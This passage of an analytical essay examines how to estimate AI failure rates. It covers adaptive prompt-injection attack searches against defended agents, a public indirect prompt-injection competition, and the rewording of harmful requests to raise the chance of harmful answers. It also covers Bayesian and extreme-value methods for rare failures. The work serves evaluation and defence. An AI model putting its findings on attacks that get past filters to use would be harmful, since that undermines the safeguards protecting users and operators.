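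*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences against a fixed attack and an adaptive attack found by automated search. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, one filter blocked the fixed attack every time but let the adaptive attack succeed in 28.0% of cases. The attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% with a second filter and from 7.2% to 15.4% with a third. The increase depended on the target model, since the first filter's rate rose only to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

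The adaptive test gave a lower rate than the fixed one in a few cases, mostly for weak defences. The search had to produce an attack different from all those it started with, so it could not return a fixed attack that already worked well. An attacker without that restriction would have kept whichever attack worked better. The rate from an adaptive test therefore reflects what one search found under its own rules and budget, and it may be well below what the best attacker could achieve.

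Other adaptive methods gave very different results with the same number of trials. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues recorded a success rate of 52.4% for their own method and 23.1% for the best of four earlier ones. Their method had an advantage because its search started from two of those earlier methods. The success rate also varied with the kind of task. With the first filter in place, it was 17.3% when the user specified the task fully and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to material the agent would read.

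### A competition with 271,588 attempts

People adapt less uniformly than programs do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 AI models for prizes. After duplicates were removed, 271,588 attempts remained. Participants saw each response and decided whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded.

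Successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates are per attempt, so they count every unsubmitted response as a success for the defence. If participants overlooked some responses that would have passed the judges, those rates are too low. The table gives three rates for the models with the lowest and highest success rates per attempt.

| Model | Successes per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success | Success rate of saved attacks |
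|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% | 45% |

For the last column, the researchers sent every model the same 2,679 attacks, each of which had succeeded against at least one model in the competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but two others did worse on this shared set. The ranking therefore depended partly on whether each model was tested on the attacks participants had aimed at it or on the shared set.

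Each model's total number of successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The probability of success could still have varied, because the total combined people of different skill working on different scenarios, and newcomers' failures could have offset the progress of those who were learning. For several models, successes also came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that participants had found an effective approach and reused it.

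A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and the published confidence intervals do not seem to allow for this. For agents that use software tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about what the binomial formula gives for 90,000 independent attempts. If the 464 participants had contributed equally and attempts by the same person had a correlation of just 0.02, the interval should have been more than twice as wide.

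When the researchers reran the saved attacks that had succeeded against each Claude and GPT model, at least half succeeded again on the same model. If all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 had shared one success probability, only about 0.5% of its reruns would have succeeded. The successes therefore came mainly from particular attacks that worked often, though not every time.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because participants distributed their effort unevenly. They also call the rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, since participants could see much more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually could. That bound is doubtful because the rates average over people of very different ability, and a skilled attacker with less information could still succeed more often than the average participant.

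### Does a probability exist against a learning opponent?

Terrorism researchers argued about this question before it arose for chatbots. A committee of the US National Research Council objected to assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks because terrorists adapt to defences. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the practice in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They argued that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, whether they concern attackers, natural hazards or engineered systems.

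Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may respond to the estimate itself. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the middle one. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening.

They also argue that the chance that an attempted attack succeeds depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose a system's vulnerability varies from day today, so that the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. An attacker who acts only when the chance is at least 50% will succeed in 75% of attempts, while one who waits for at least 90% will succeed in 95% of attempts against the same system.

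An attacker's choice depends on information as well as patience. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender who knows only this would be certain that the attacker will choose B. If the attacker can first find out whether B will work, the probability of choosing B is 60% and of choosing A is 40%. If the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A when both would work, the probabilities are 42% for B, 30% for A and 28% for no attack. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out cannot tell which of these probabilities apply. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in a follow-up, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that analysts cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge the analysts lack.

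Bayesians treat ignorance about an opponent as a kind of uncertainty. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), a Bayesian should be comfortable assigning subjective probabilities to an opponent's goals, beliefs and resources. A model of the opponent's decision can then convert these into probabilities of particular actions. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a more testable version for AI, because an experiment can estimate the attack success probability they define once the evaluator has fixed the threat model.

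The two sides are closer than they first appear. Brown and Cox recommend modelling an attacker's future information. When several models remain plausible, they propose considering all the resulting probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected outcome is least bad. On the other side, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* acknowledges that defenders usually do not know an opponent's aims, beliefs or resources. Chouldechova and colleagues' probability applies only to the conditions the evaluator specified.

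There is a stronger case for treating the failure rate in a controlled test as a probability, even when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. A tester can restart an automated attacker with an empty memory and repeat the whole search many times, so the searches can be i.i.d. even though the attempts within each search are not. People cannot forget what they learned, so repeating a test with human attackers requires new people of similar skill who have not shared their discoveries.

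For deployed systems, the sceptics have the better argument. No test can show which method the next attacker will choose, and two methods with equal budgets had success rates of 52.4% and 23.1% against the same model. An evaluator can measure each method's rate and report the range. To turn that range into a single forecast, the evaluator must also estimate how likely attackers are to use each method. That estimate relies on judgement, and the likelihoods can change when the evaluator publishes the results.

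### When the developer fixes what the test found

Defenders also adapt, by fixing the failures they find. Suppose ten kinds of request each make up 0.2% of use and always cause a failure, so the overall failure rate is 2%. A search finds six of them, and the developer fixes those six. If the fixes work and cause no new failures, the rate in ordinary use falls to 0.8%. The 2% figure is then out of date, but rerunning the prompts that the search found would give 0%. An attacker who discovers one of the four remaining kinds could still succeed every time.

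The developer therefore needs a new random sample to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, and a new search to estimate how easily attackers can find the remaining failures. The new search should not start only from the attacks that worked before, because the developer has just blocked them.

The same problem affects the five-nines method. Kim and colleagues suggest using what the sampler finds to fix systematic failures. If a fix removes every failure among the risky 1% of problems in the earlier example, the old sampler will still take half its draws from them. Its weights will remain correct, but every remaining failure will be outside that group and have a weight of 1.98 rather than 0.02, so the estimate will be less precise than one from the same number of random draws. The sampler must learn again from the repaired system.

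Published rates also go out of date as developers fix their models. The competition's organisers gave developers the attacks used against their models, so later versions may resist many of them. The published rates describe how the models performed against the participants during the contest, before those fixes.

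## Assessing rare failures when constancy is in doubt

Failures become rarer as developers fix the ones they find, and tests of stability lose power. A log of 3,000 successes and no failures passes every test of dispersion and order, because its outcomes can be arranged in only one way. Such a log puts an upper limit on the failure rate but provides almost no evidence about whether the rate changed.

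### What a clean record can rule out

If every attempt fails independently with probability p, setting the chance of n clean attempts, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95% limit for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

For 3,000 attempts the limit is about 0.1%. If the attempts are independent but their failure probabilities vary, the same limit applies to the average probability but not to the latest one. A system that never failed in the first 2,000 attempts and then had a 0.3% chance of failing on each of the last 1,000 would still complete all 3,000 without failing about 5% of the time.

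Repeating prompts can weaken the limit much more. If the tester ran 100 prompts 30 times each, and every prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, and the limit on the share of prompts that fail is about 3%.

A change in the failure rate is hard to detect from only a few failures. Suppose the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% between two periods of 3,000 attempts each, so the expected counts are three failures and then six. Even if the rate had stayed constant, nine failures would split at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time. An exact test at the 5% level would detect the doubling only about 9% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester would need about 24,000 attempts in each period.

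### Setting a tolerable change in advance

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the rate held steady:

1. Before seeing the data, the tester chooses a margin, the largest change in the rate that would be tolerable.
2. The tester assumes that the rate changed by at least that much.
3. The tester claims stability only if the data reject both a rise and a fall of that size, each at the 5% level.

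The 90% confidence interval for the change in failure rate must lie entirely within the margin. The margin should depend on the consequences. For a service with a million uses a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more failures a day.

Three failures in 3,000 attempts in each period would not be enough to show that the rate had changed by less than that margin. The estimated change is zero, but the 90% interval extends about 0.13 percentage points either side of it. If the true rate were constant at 0.1%, the tester would need about 17,000 attempts per period for an 80% chance of showing that it had changed by less than 0.1 points.

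Two periods of 3,000 attempts without a failure would meet the margin, because neither rate is likely to have exceeded 0.1%. Yet if the rate had risen tenfold, from 0.005% to 0.05%, both periods would still have no failures about 19% of the time. A margin expressed as a ratio would guard against this, but testing it requires observed failures, about 36 in each period to show that the rate neither doubled nor halved. The same approach works for differences between prompts. The tester chooses the largest tolerable correlation between attempts at the same prompt and checks that the data exclude anything larger.

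### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software rarely have many failures to study, so they also draw on other evidence, such as design reviews and the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the assessor's starting beliefs. Few assessors can justify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate to represent those beliefs.

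Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks for only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It considers every starting distribution consistent with them and reports the lowest confidence that any of these distributions supports after the test. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a higher value, b. In the worst case, the good systems all have a rate of exactly ε and the bad ones have rates just above b, where they are most likely to pass the test. After n clean, independent attempts, the confidence in the claim is

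θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

An assessor who starts 70% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01% can be 97% confident that it is at most 0.1% after 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the assessor's initial confidence were 10%, the final confidence would be only 62%.

The method can require more or less testing than classical statistics, depending on the assessor's prior confidence in the system. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to support 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical answer is 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

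### When attempts may be correlated

These figures assume independent attempts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with two unknown quantities: the overall failure probability x, and the probability λ that a failure follows another failure. After a success, the probability of failure is (1 − λ)x/(1 − x), which keeps the overall rate at x. The chance of n clean attempts is therefore

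(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the attempts are independent and the chance of a clean record is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every attempt repeats the outcome of the first, and the chance is 1 − x however long the test runs. Test prompts that are all unusually easy, or a judge that misses failures, can have a similar effect.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), one example is a nuclear reactor's protection system that is simple enough to have no faults at all. The assessor is 70% confident that it has none and wants to show that it fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Britain's Sizewell B power station had the same target for its backup protection system. If φ is the assessor's prior probability that outcomes are positively correlated, a clean record can never raise confidence above

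θ/[θ + (1 − b)φ].

With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, confidence cannot exceed 93.3%. To reach 99%, the assessor would need other evidence that brought φ below about 0.7%. If φ were 30%, testing would barely change the assessor's confidence.

The outlook is worse for a system that certainly has some faults, as any large language model does. In another of the paper's examples, the assessor starts 75% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. The table gives the conservative confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000, and its last column repeats the calculation for the nuclear example. A "5% doubt" means φ is 5%.

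| Clean attempts | Independence certain | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, possibly no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% | 93% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% | 93% |

With a 5% doubt, and if a perfect system is ruled out, confidence peaks at about 36,000 failure-free attempts and then falls towards zero. A system that fails once in 100,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. A worse system whose outcomes are perfectly correlated has a 99.99% chance, so a failure-free record of that length is evidence for the worse system.

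Even a tiny doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper limit on a failure rate. Salako and Zhao report that after 100,000 clean runs, the 99% upper limit is 4.7 in 100,000 for an assessor who is certain the runs are independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of just 0.35%, the limit is one in ten, about 2,000 times as high. More clean runs cannot weaken the explanation that the runs were clean because they were correlated, so once its probability exceeds 1%, 99% confidence requires a much higher limit.

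### Why one failure can increase confidence

A single failure among successes rules out perfect correlation, because perfectly correlated attempts would all have the same outcome. The most threatening remaining explanation is a weaker correlation, and a long run without failures is evidence against it.

If one attempt in the middle of the table's 300,000 fails, the conservative confidence rises from 43% to 99%. This assumes the assessor is sure that the failure rate is at least one in a million, because the calculation needs a lower limit once failures occur. For a bad system, the value of λ that best fits the record falls from 1 to about 0.93. Even with that value, a bad system would produce this record only about an eighth as often as a system whose attempts fail independently at a rate of one in 100,000.

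In Salako and Zhao's self-driving example, further failures did not keep helping. Each one greatly increased the testing required, and consecutive failures increased it even more. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as their confidence in the system, no number of failure-free attempts supports the claim.

An assessor can also look for evidence against the pessimistic explanations, as Salako and Zhao recommend, without waiting for a failure. For a chatbot, the assessor could mix known failures into the responses to see whether the judge catches them, and compare the test prompts with logs of actual use.

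The model is better suited to doubts about independence than to doubts about constancy. It assumes that x and λ stay fixed and that each outcome depends only on the one before. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that it cannot represent software updates or periodic changes in the failure rate. If the system has changed, the assessor needs a way to decide how much weight to give the old record.

### Carrying evidence into a new context

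One approach is to state how confident the assessor is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues applied this to a self-driving car that had completed 69 million miles without a death in city A and then moved to city B. They assumed a constant death rate within each city. The number of further clean miles needed to show that the car was as safe as human drivers in city B depended on the assessor's confidence that B was no more dangerous for it:

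- With certainty, no further miles.
- With 99% confidence, about 19 million.
- With 80% confidence, about 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what city A required. The assessor began 90% confident that the car was safe in city A, but believed only that it was probably no less safe in city B. The same mathematics applies when the software changes within the same city. An extremely long clean record in the old setting can increase the testing required in the new one, because it makes the old setting look exceptionally safe.

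*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a framework that adds a direct belief about the new context. Its example is an unchanged car driven in the same city in winter and then in summer. The paper assumes 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. It also assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

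The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper gives this claim a confidence of 84.4% with no winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter scenarios add almost nothing. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

These figures do not appear to be the worst case that the method promises. Without winter evidence, a distribution that meets all the stated conditions gives 82.7%. With the 1,000 winter scenarios, the following distribution also meets them and gives 84.7%:

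| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |
| 10% | Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

Unless the authors used a condition that the paper does not state, the old evidence is worth considerably less than they calculate.

Old logs also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record each failure but not its type, such as whether a safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that omitting the type can make a claim too optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the log conservatively.

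### A range of estimates for language models

In November 2025, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues) adapted these ideas to chatbots. The method divides a model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. Its inputs are the number of successes and attempts in each subdomain, a range of starting beliefs, and the operational profile.

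Each subdomain has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution shared across its domain. Results in one subdomain therefore inform estimates for the others, especially those with little data. The assessor gives ranges for the settings that govern this distribution. The method calculates results across those ranges, then averages them over subdomains and domains, weighted by the operational profile. The output is a lower and an upper curve that bound the possible distributions for the model's reliability. This range comes from uncertainty about the starting beliefs, whereas Walley and Fine's comes from fluctuations in the observed frequency.

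A coin toss shows the principle. After three heads in ten tosses, a beta distribution with starting parameters α and β gives an estimated probability of heads of (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). If the assessor allows both parameters to be anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow for its own formula.)

The choice of α matters most when failures are rare. For 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, raising α from 0.1 to 1 with β fixed at 1 moves the estimated failure rate only from 2.01% to 2.10%. For no failures in 3,000 attempts, the same change moves the estimate from 0.003% to 0.033%, a tenfold increase.

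The operational profile can matter just as much. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o averaged 44.6% success on two coding benchmarks and 73.1% on two reading benchmarks. Its expected success rate would be about 47% for a user whose tasks were 90% coding and 10% reading, and about 70% for a user with the reverse mix. The method also estimates the chance of completing several tasks in a row. At those rates, the chance of completing ten would be about 0.06% for the first user and 2.9% for the second.

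Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so they weighted the benchmarks by size. They also assume that tasks are independent and that each runs in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The method is therefore unsuitable for agents that carry information from one task to the next, and its band does not allow for a success rate that drifts.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

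A test of a few thousand prompts may miss failures that will appear among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, tries to predict them from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. It measures the probability p that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour and converts it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The next step comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls along a straight line at the highest scores. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If a and b are its slope and intercept, the score exceeded by one prompt in n is

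−(ln n + b)/a.

Equivalently, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its previous value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives a failure probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and doing so once more gives about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

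The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes and models. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

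One specific answer is only a small part of the risk, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses repeatedly and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in them. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half.

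*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a response that a judge considers harmful. It uses weighted sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial systems.

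To forecast the worst case, they estimate F(τ), the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, a batch of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. If none of about 2,300 test prompts has a failure probability above τ, the zero-failure limit still allows up to 0.13% of prompts to exceed τ. Based on the data alone, the chance of meeting at least one such prompt among 5,400 new ones could then be anything from zero to 99.9%. The extreme-value step narrows this range only by assuming a shape for the unseen tail.

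Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on 7,725 prompts, made by rewording 309 harmful requests 25 times each. They used a random 30% to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. Nearly every request also had rewordings in both groups, so the experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings but doesn't test it on new requests.

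Both methods assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications, but they tested neither change. The rewording experiment suggests that the assumption of a constant distribution could be fragile. Rewording one request raised the probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

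A small new group of users could also make a forecast wrong. If one prompt in 1,000 came from a new source and failed 10% of the time, these prompts would cause about ten failures in every 100,000 uses. A test drawn entirely from the old source would include none of these prompts, so extrapolating from its ten highest scores could not predict the new failures.
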